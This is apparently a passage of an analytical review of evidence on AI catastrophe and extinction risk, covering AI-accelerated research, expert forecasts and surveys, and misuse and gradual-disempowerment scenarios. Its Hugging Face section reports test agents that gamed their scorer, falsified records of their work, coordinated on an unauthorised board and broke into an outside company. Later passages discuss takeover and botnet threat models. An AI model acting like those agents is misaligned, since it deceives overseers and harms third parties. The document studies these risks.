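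The most important new evidence on self-improvement comes from METR's 11-week study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which used internal data and interviews with about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on its own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

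Lorica notes that estimates of the effect range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Much of the evidence again comes from tasks with clear answers. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

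Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster. He may be right, but without those details readers have to trust METR on much of its case.

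Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, or it may speed up tasks that were not holding the research back. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

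The acceleration still surprised some people who were already worried. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a large effect either. Sceptics should give more weight to a result that exceeds the expectations of the people most concerned about it than to one those people had predicted.

None of this is the self-improvement that El Louadi had in mind. People still direct Anthropic's research and use AI mainly as an assistant. According to McCandlish's summary of METR's findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, though METR saw signs that it would soon contribute more without help.

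A large speed-up can also level off. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research, but each generation of models adds only half as much speed as the one before. The pace goes from 1 to 2, then 2.5, then 2.75, and never reaches 3. If each generation instead adds as much as the last, the pace has no ceiling. A pace of about 2 fits both patterns, so it can't show whether the process will sustain itself. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

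El Louadi's first item is therefore still missing, but his reason for expecting it to stay missing has weakened. He claimed that AI improves only because people put more resources into it, and METR's study is evidence that AI itself now contributes. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

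### The attack on Hugging Face

Since the summer of 2026, it has been harder to claim that nobody has observed strategic behaviour in AI systems. In July, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing how well they could exploit weaknesses in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the three learned from six days at OpenAI's offices, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in a separate post.

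About 1,200 agents, each running in a separate environment, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. One agent had set up the board after deciding it could not solve its task legitimately. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so they spent days working out how to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

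Some agents deliberately ended their own attempts to gather information for the others, and some tried to cover their tracks. In more than 7% of the transcripts, the investigators found false records of what an agent had done, although all the examples they saw were easily noticed tests. Agents also tried to rewrite past records, but the investigators did not see them alter the originals. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

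The investigators may have missed worse behaviour, because nearly all their data came from one week. OpenAI has said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that the break-in to its own systems continued after that week. The investigators also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

One reading of the attack is that it resulted from learned tactics and poor security. In training, developers reward agents for high scores, and these agents did whatever seemed likely to get them a passing score. There is no sign that they planned to take over anything larger. The Los Angeles Times column blamed OpenAI for switching off the guardrails, and better isolation and monitoring might well have prevented the attack. This is roughly the kind of accident that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

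Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, sees the attack as an early stage of losing control. Giving her personal view, she wrote that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. They could then protect themselves from its security systems and influence the models it builds next, while the company and eventually governments came to depend on them. "Halfway" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring takeovers, and each later step she describes would need its own evidence.

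The first reading is less reassuring than it sounds, because the agents sought information, access to other people's computers and ways to escape detection, all for the sake of a test score, as instrumental convergence predicts. Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't require a love of power, but that gave him no reason to expect this behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that training would make systems persistent in this way, so the attack supports their account of how unwanted goals arise. It is much weaker evidence for their claim that a superintelligence would win, and it has almost no bearing on whether everyone would then die.

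The attack also weakens one of El Louadi's arguments. He took language models' tendency to flatter their users as a sign that they defer to people rather than pursue aims of their own. But flattery and cheating could have the same cause, because both can earn high marks from the person or program doing the scoring.

Most of the activity came from an internal model that the investigators called "highly persistent", while another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5%. This could mean that some ways of training AI are much safer than others, but the shares also depend on how many agents ran on each model. The attack will look like an engineering failure if agents stop behaving like this once companies improve their safeguards, but Cotra's reading will become more convincing if agents keep finding ways around much better safeguards.

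The attack was not an isolated case. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many tasks agents attempted and how many incidents went unnoticed or unreported. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and give outside experts access to the models and their training data to investigate the worst ones.

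None of these incidents meets El Louadi's third condition, lethal misalignment that nobody can fix. He also claimed, without citing a source, that rates of catastrophic failure had fallen by orders of magnitude year after year. Even if that was true of chatbots, the agents of 2026 had much more freedom to act. The third condition is a poor warning sign, because by the time anyone observed it, it would be too late to act.

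### What current systems still lack

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report judged that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. The attack on Hugging Face is a chance to check whether that is still true.

The agents in July made some progress on most of the abilities that Axios listed as missing. They got into another company's systems and escaped effective oversight for days. They kept long projects going by passing work from one agent to another, though a project of several days is far less demanding than a plan of months or years. Their attempts to hide their actions were mostly clumsy. Greenblatt mentions no attempt to resist shutdown, and the agents that ended their own attempts were not trying to keep themselves running.

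The International AI Safety Report's judgement therefore still seems right. Agents that can break into a company's computers are a long way from being able to hold power against governments that are trying to stop them. METR also rated the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models as low. But this evidence does little to settle the larger dispute, because Yudkowsky and Soares agree that present systems are too weak to take over.

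The reason the systems are safe matters more. If they are safe only because they are too weak to take control, that protection will disappear as they improve. To be confident about stronger systems, people would need evidence that AI behaves well when it could misbehave, but in July hundreds of agents misbehaved when they had the opportunity.

### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

Four years after the release of ChatGPT, AI has not caused a catastrophe that killed millions. This is evidence about the risk over that period, but it rules out only very high estimates. If the risk had been the same every year, it would have had to be above about 53% a year for four years without a catastrophe to be a surprise, with less than a 5% chance of happening.

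Much lower risks are almost impossible to detect this way. Evan Hubinger's figure of 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. If that risk had applied since 2022, humanity would have had a 96% chance of getting this far, compared with 100% if there were no risk. If we had considered Hubinger's figure and zero risk equally likely at the start, the four years would lower our confidence in Hubinger's figure from 50% to 49%.

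Even this small change is too large, because Hubinger's figure is for the next decade, and he thinks present models pose little risk. More dangerous models may still cause a catastrophe even though these have not. The evidence should matter much more to anyone who expected a disaster by now. Someone who put the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2026 at 50% gave what actually happened half the probability that a complete sceptic did.

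The absence of smaller disasters, such as an AI-assisted plague that killed thousands, is more informative. Anyone who expected such attacks as soon as powerful models became widely available should now think the attacks are harder to carry out than they thought. This supports Eric Xing, who stresses how hard it is to turn a design into a working virus, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who trust existing defences more than most people who fear AI do. It hardly affects Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because a machine that intended to take over would have good reason to avoid causing trouble until it could win.

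If people who worry about AI catastrophe expect systems to cause no serious trouble until they are strong enough to take over, years without trouble don't count for or against their view. Both sides would learn more from how capable systems behave when there is no sign that anyone is watching. Developers can test this before a system is strong enough to take over, but the tests become less reliable as systems get better at recognising them.

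## What experts and forecasters estimate

Four years without an AI catastrophe are consistent with either a small yearly risk or none, so journalists and politicians often ask what experts think. The typical AI researcher puts the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at about 10%, while the typical forecaster with a strong record puts the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 at well under 1%.

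### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, ran this tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, with excellent records at predicting events up to two years ahead, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes four stages, in which participants made forecasts alone, then with others from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so FRI paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

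Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers of a forecasting tournament on existential risks hoped to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill to produce shared estimates. Few people changed their minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

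A catastrophe in the tournament meant that more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, died within five years. The median forecasts for AI were:

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Extinction divided by catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The experts' 12% comes from You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and their 3% comes from Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. Using the Field Guide's 3.9% for extinction instead would raise the last figure from a quarter to about a third.

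The last column shows roughly how likely each group thought an AI catastrophe, if it happened, would be to kill everyone. The experts' figure is 1.4 times the superforecasters', but the experts thought a catastrophe was nearly six times as likely to happen. The groups therefore disagree much more about whether a catastrophe will happen than about whether it would kill everyone.

The superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI is low mainly because they doubt that an AI catastrophe will happen this century, which matters to anyone who cites them as a reason to set extinction aside. They put the chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 0.8% and of extinction at 0.01%, a ratio of one in 80, so they seem to agree with RAND that a plague would leave survivors. For AI their ratio is more than one in six, so they don't appear to think the same obstacles would protect people from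 AI.

Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median forecast for catastrophe can mislead, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three people give catastrophe a 2%, 10% and 20% chance, and extinction a 1%, 0.1% and 10% chance respectively. The first and third people think a catastrophe would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, but dividing the medians (1% by 10%) gives only 10%.

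The experts may not have been typical either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter on FRI's announcement suggested that joining a forecasting tournament was more unusual for an expert than for a superforecaster, so the tournament may have attracted experts especially open to strange ideas.

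The wording of the question could matter even more. In a separate FRI survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee thought this affected the tournament less, because experts had usually formed a view beforehand and superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could greatly change an estimate of 0.38%.

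### Bringing sceptics and worriers together

FRI then ran a smaller study with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes it as a test of adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They exchanged arguments and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds.

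The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Neither side moved much towards the other. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the economy below 1% of today's for at least a million years. Permanent rule by machines would not count on its own.

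One of the most useful questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the participants' answers implied that settling it would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point. The remaining disagreement was largely about the burden of proof. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and wanted strong evidence for such an extraordinary claim. The concerned group thought that building something more capable than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise.

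In the earlier tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term questions. If both sides expect much the same next few years, what happens in those years can't show which side is right about 2100, so new evidence may do little to bring them together.

The sceptics and the concerned participants were much closer on the longer term. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that AI would have severe effects on humanity within the next thousand years. These effects included extinction, a large fall in population and very low wellbeing. Because the question covered milder outcomes as well as a longer period, nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from each. The sceptics may therefore dispute more than the date, since a person could think a miserable future under AI quite likely and still think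 extinction almost impossible.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, published its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but gathered the answers in December 2024, before the agents and incidents that revived the debate. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures.

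A quarter of the researchers who answered the survey put the risk at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything, and he is right that there is no consensus. But about half put the risk at 10% or more, so the worry extends well beyond a few activists and company insiders.

AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people, but only about 10% replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. If everyone who didn't reply thought the risk was zero, around 760 published researchers would still have put it at 10% or more, but the typical researcher would have put it at zero. The survey also probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less of their research.

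Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey's questions take the danger for granted. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made the survey look less reliable than it is. The wording of the questions does affect the answers, but not enough to make a widespread worry rare. In the 2023 survey, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question.

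*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Learning the arguments might make people worry, or people who already worry might be more likely to learn them. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why a low priority is not an exclusion

A survey from University College London seems to contradict AI Impacts' result. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues report asking 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. *Nature* reported the finding in April 2026, and Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) treated the 3% as the share of researchers who worry about existential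 risk at all.

The question allowed only one answer, so it measured each person's top concern. Only 10.6% gave the most common answer, malicious use. Another 7.1% named jobs, but that doesn't mean the other 93% had ruled out job losses. Some of those who named malicious use may have been thinking of engineered plagues, which could cause a catastrophe. The researchers also counted worries about "alignment and control" separately, at 4%, though these worries can be about losing control of AI.

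Survey answers about misinformation depend heavily on the question. About 9% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents named it as their main worry. In AI Impacts' survey, taken later the same year, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The two samples differ, but both consist mostly of people who publish AI research, and that difference is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 9% versus 83%.

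The answers of MIT's panel of 272 experts show the same pattern within one group. The panel judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Yet *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that when each expert chose three top concerns, even the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. People can therefore think a risk serious without putting it among their top three. These figures are weak evidence about extinction, since financial losses alone could count as catastrophic.

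A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance this century could reasonably answer that way, because they may worry more about harm that is already happening or a problem their own work could help solve. A survey can show whether researchers rule out extinction only if it includes that question. Some clearly do dismiss the idea of a rogue machine. One of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents wrote that they worried instead about how people would use much stupider systems.

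O'Donovan and colleagues fairly object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as though they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Their own question avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how likely researchers think an outcome is. They conclude that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, but a list of main worries is not enough to support that conclusion.

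Opinion may also have changed since 2024. AI Impacts found that 34% of researchers preferred faster AI development and 34% preferred slower. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of any change is uncertain.

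### Whether the numbers say anything about the world

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *Prophecy*, a book about prediction and power, thinks we can learn very little from the estimates. "Predictions are all over the place because we are clueless," she writes in a passage quoted by The Irish Times. She adds that people's wishes influence their forecasts and that some warnings may be marketing. She also thinks paying so much attention to the forecasts increases the danger, because frightened people may give power to those who promise safety.

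To show how widely estimates vary, the newspaper cites a 2023 forecast by nine "expert forecasters", who gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. It doesn't name the nine or say where they published the figure, so readers can't check how they were chosen or what they were asked. The newspaper sets this figure beside 2.1% and 0.38% from FRI's tournament, a separate exercise that asked about 2100. It attributes those two figures to superforecasters "and other experts", but the experts' own figures were several times higher.

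These three numbers are about different outcomes and periods, so some of the spread comes from differences between the questions. FRI's later study is better evidence for Véliz's argument, because its participants answered the same question after discussing it at length, and the two groups' medians still differed by a factor of about 170. At least one group must be badly wrong, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which.

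But people who decline to give a number can still be making a judgement about the size of the risk. Véliz makes such a judgement when she says that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. A government that lets companies build superintelligence is treating the risk as small enough to accept, even if it never states a percentage. If it would have stopped them at a 5% risk, it is acting as though the risk is below 5%. Stating the figure lets other people challenge it.

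Axios notes that inside an AI company, a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Someone who thought FRI's two groups were equally likely to be right would average their estimates of 20% and 0.12% and get about 10%. Hubinger's figure and the median in AI Impacts' survey might partly reflect this kind of uncertainty. A person would need to know a good deal to be sure the risk is zero, so ignorance doesn't justify acting as if it were.

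Estimates of the risk can also depend on what people are expected to do about it, since the future, as Véliz put it, "gets produced" rather than predicted. A forecaster may give a low figure because they expect governments to restrict dangerous AI. A reader of Hanania's essay pointed out that it would then make no sense to cite that figure as a reason not to restrict it.

### How well forecasters have predicted AI

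The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. This weakens the usual reason for preferring the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk, which is that they forecast better.

Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than either group had predicted on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that the superforecasters were further off. The superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that,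 across the AI advances that happened, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. These averages exaggerate the error because they leave out the advances that didn't happen, but both groups also underestimated the test scores.

AI researchers have made the same mistake. In 2016 the median respondent to AI Impacts' survey gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By the end of 2024 that date had moved 19 years closer, to 2042. People who keep revising their forecasts in one direction should suspect that they haven't revised them enough. The researchers' dates also depend heavily on wording, since they didn't expect every occupation to be automated until 2098.

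A forecaster who underestimated AI progress has not necessarily underestimated its danger. A person can expect AI to win mathematics competitions and still think it will stay under human control, so a superforecaster whose low risk estimate depends on that belief has little reason to change the estimate. A superforecaster whose estimate was low because they thought dangerous AI would take until well after 2100 has much more reason to change it, because faster progress brings that danger into the period the forecast covers.

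## What risks remain if extinction is excluded, and whether the response changes

Ruling out extinction leaves most of the catastrophe risk that forecasters estimate. The superforecasters' median figures in FRI's tournament imply that about four in five AI catastrophes would leave survivors. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that AI systems making forecasts for a newer project put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They also estimate the chance of much smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths, so people can check the systems' record without waiting for a huge disaster.

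### Misuse, accidents and concentrated power

People can do great harm with an AI system that never disobeys them. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue that the damage people fear from a rogue AI is far more likely to come from a "rogue human" with AI's help, and could come much sooner. Their argument is strongest for disasters short of extinction, because many people have wanted to kill thousands of others but very few have wanted to kill everyone. AI developers and the government institutes that assess AI in Britain and the United States now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*.

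A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal also considers misuse the more obvious danger. Its two authors have spent much of their careers criticising predictions of environmental doom, and they claim no special knowledge of AI. They call misalignment an incoherent idea because people apply the term both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that hacks a website to solve a difficult problem. Their complaint about loose language is fair, but the two cases are easy to separate. Making the bioweapon is misuse, because the model does what its user wants, while hacking the website is misalignment, because nobody intended the model to do it.

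The essay adds that every high-profile incident has involved models whose limits were being tested, and compares this to pushing a prototype aircraft to extremes to find out how it fails. Finding out how models fail is a good reason to keep testing, but Hugging Face was a real company that had not agreed to take part.

Misaligned agents could cause a disaster without being strong enough to hold power afterwards. In September, Amodei warned that a swarm of agents might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months by building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* says this deserves serious investigation but needs much better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor, who usually argue against such warnings, don't think this one is obviously impossible. In Normal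 Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they recall that Narayanan taught students five years ago that cascading failures could bring down essentially the whole internet for a long time. People could rebuild it, but many might die first if hospitals and food suppliers could not work without it.

A small group could also use obedient AI to take power. Lazar and colleagues think history shows that the greatest danger from a technology is that the people who control it will use it to gather wealth and power. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. A ruler whose machines did that work would have much less to fear. If such a regime lasted forever, it would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died and no AI disobeyed. Better alignment might help the ruler by making the machines more reliable.

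### Mass death without a rogue AI

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways in which AI could lead to "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans. Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2026 and then announced that he was leaving his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI, according to Daalder, in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*. The taxonomy asks whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. Each scenario goes under the first answer that fits:

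- Nobody. Robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all work and come to outnumber human voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve.
- A state. Rival countries program fleets of drones to attack whenever an enemy crosses a line. Each automatic reply triggers a bigger one until almost everyone is dead.
- An institution. Robotics companies go to war with governments, and one company releases a plague, hoping to bargain with a vaccine that only its own staff have.
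- A few individuals. People get used to committing atrocities in realistic simulations, and some of them come to want the real destruction of humanity.
- An AI system.

Four of the five routes don't require an AI that wants to kill people. In the drone war, the machines follow their instructions exactly. The starvation story involves a loss of control, since people can no longer change how the economy works and the machines kill those who rebel, but nobody sets out to exterminate humanity.

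The taxonomy covers every possible case because of how its questions divide them, but that doesn't make any of the stories likely. Critch and Tsimerman present them as possibilities that people can avoid. The stories about starvation, drones and robotics companies also depend on machines that can run mines, factories and farms with very little human help, and Richards and colleagues consider such machines a long way off. But RAND's point that some people would survive hardly affects the taxonomy, because a disaster that killed 99% of humanity would still count as omnicide.

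### How smaller harms could add up

An existential catastrophe might also have no single cause. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways it could happen. On the "decisive" view, an abrupt, large-scale event causes it, such as a superintelligence seizing control. On the "accumulative" view, which Kasirzadeh defends, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until some shock causes a collapse from which it never recovers.

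The smaller disruptions come from harms that people usually treat as a separate, less serious subject: unaccountable systems, bias, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and damage to political, economic and environmental stability. These harms can make one another worse. For example, a flood of fake reports might lead people to distrust all news. If a pandemic followed, they might ignore health officials, and a cyberattack on the power grid could then hit hospitals that were already full. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may change the climate irreversibly.

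AI could make permanent collapse more likely even if it never causes the final shock. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society faces ten severe shocks in a century, such as wars and pandemics, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing permanent collapse. The total risk is about 1%. If accumulated damage from AI raises the chance to 2% per shock, the total is about 18%. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that the present harms of AI could magnify other existential risks in this way.

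Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject most arguments for existential risk, take gradual erosion seriously. They point out that chatbots send far fewer readers to news sites than search engines do, which speeds up the decline of journalism. They think people get used to this sort of decay because it is slow and happens everywhere.

The weak point of the accumulative view is its claim that the collapse would be permanent. Societies repair damage, so the harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than people can deal with them. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical threshold lies, so it is hard to say whether a society is approaching it. The accumulative view gives a good reason to measure how well institutions recover from shocks, but it doesn't yet show that AI is pushing them towards irreversible failure.

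### Losing influence without a collapse

Society might also keep running smoothly while people lose their say in it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they can't function without them. Employers need workers, who can demand wages, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, who can resist. If AI systems did the work, fought the wars and produced most of the culture, these institutions could grow less responsive to what people want.

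People would still have votes and property, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that losing influence in one area would weaken people's influence in the others. For instance, companies that run on AI could use their wealth to change the law, and a government that got most of its revenue from those companies would have little reason to stop them. This could happen without any AI system planning it, if employers, officials and customers each chose the cheaper or better service.

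The argument depends on how much of people's influence comes from being useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments pay them pensions, partly because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and nobody has seen a society in which hardly anyone's labour mattered. States that depend on oil revenue are perhaps the nearest example. Many give citizens little say in government, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one.

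This path could still lead to extinction. In Critch and Tsimerman's starvation story, people lose their economic and political power first and their food supply later. The argument that no weapon could kill everyone doesn't rule out extinction of this kind.

### How much worse extinction would be

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much bigger.

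If we count only people now alive, the majority is right. The 99% war would kill about 8.1 billion of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, and killing everyone would add 82 million deaths. Parfit also counted the people who could live later. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for about another billion. If the survivors rebuilt and eventually had 100 million children a year, a trillion more people would be born over the next 10,000 years, over 100 times the present population.

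Not everyone thinks losing those lives would be bad. On one view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. Extinction would then be about 1% worse than the 99% war. If every additional good life makes the world better, extinction is vastly worse. Many people's views fall in between, perhaps because they want human culture to continue but don't feel there must be as many people as possible. The comparison also depends on whether the survivors would recover and their descendants would have good lives.

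Suppose an argument convinces someone that a disaster with a 3% chance would kill 99% of people rather than everyone. The expected number of deaths falls only from 246 million to 244 million, so someone who counts only people alive today should be almost as worried as before. Someone who gives most weight to future generations should be much less worried if the survivors would rebuild and govern themselves. But if machines or a dictator would rule the survivors forever, most of what this person values could still be lost.

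### Whether warnings of extinction are a distraction

Critics argue that talk of extinction does harm by drawing attention and money away from problems that AI is already causing. AI systems have wrongly denied people state benefits, produced hate speech and mistranslated refugees' testimony. In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, Ahmed (2023) objects that the British government's AI Safety Summit that November relied on an idea of safety that left out harms like these. She and her colleagues at Princeton studied how a few small communities worried about existential risk came to fund research, advise people on careers and influence policy. Newcomers who don't share those communities' beliefs still have to pass through institutions the communities shaped. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that because researchers have limited resources, they should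 deal with the more urgent harms first.

Events in 2026 strengthened the argument. According to Normal Tech, the hacks by AI agents over the summer got a few headlines, while Coxon's resignation and his prediction that AI could kill everyone got orders of magnitude more attention. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the people giving such warnings are sincere, but think the warnings are mistaken and overshadow better-supported dangers. They also note that at least 11 high-level panels have recommended ways to prepare for pandemics since 2009, and that governments never carried out most of the recommendations. But that neglect began long before P(doom) was famous, so fear of AI can't be the main cause.

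Swoboda and colleagues split the distraction argument into causal claims and find them largely unsupported. One claim is that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Another is that such talk makes politicians neglect present harms. But California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

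Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible because, for example, removing bias from training data may do nothing about existential risk. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned on that risk, but anyone can check their examples. The main limitation is that the examples show only that politicians kept acting on present harms. Politicians might have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

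Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether concern about AI catastrophe distracts people from current harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Institutions could still neglect current harms even if individuals don't, because the time a committee spends on one bill is not available for another.

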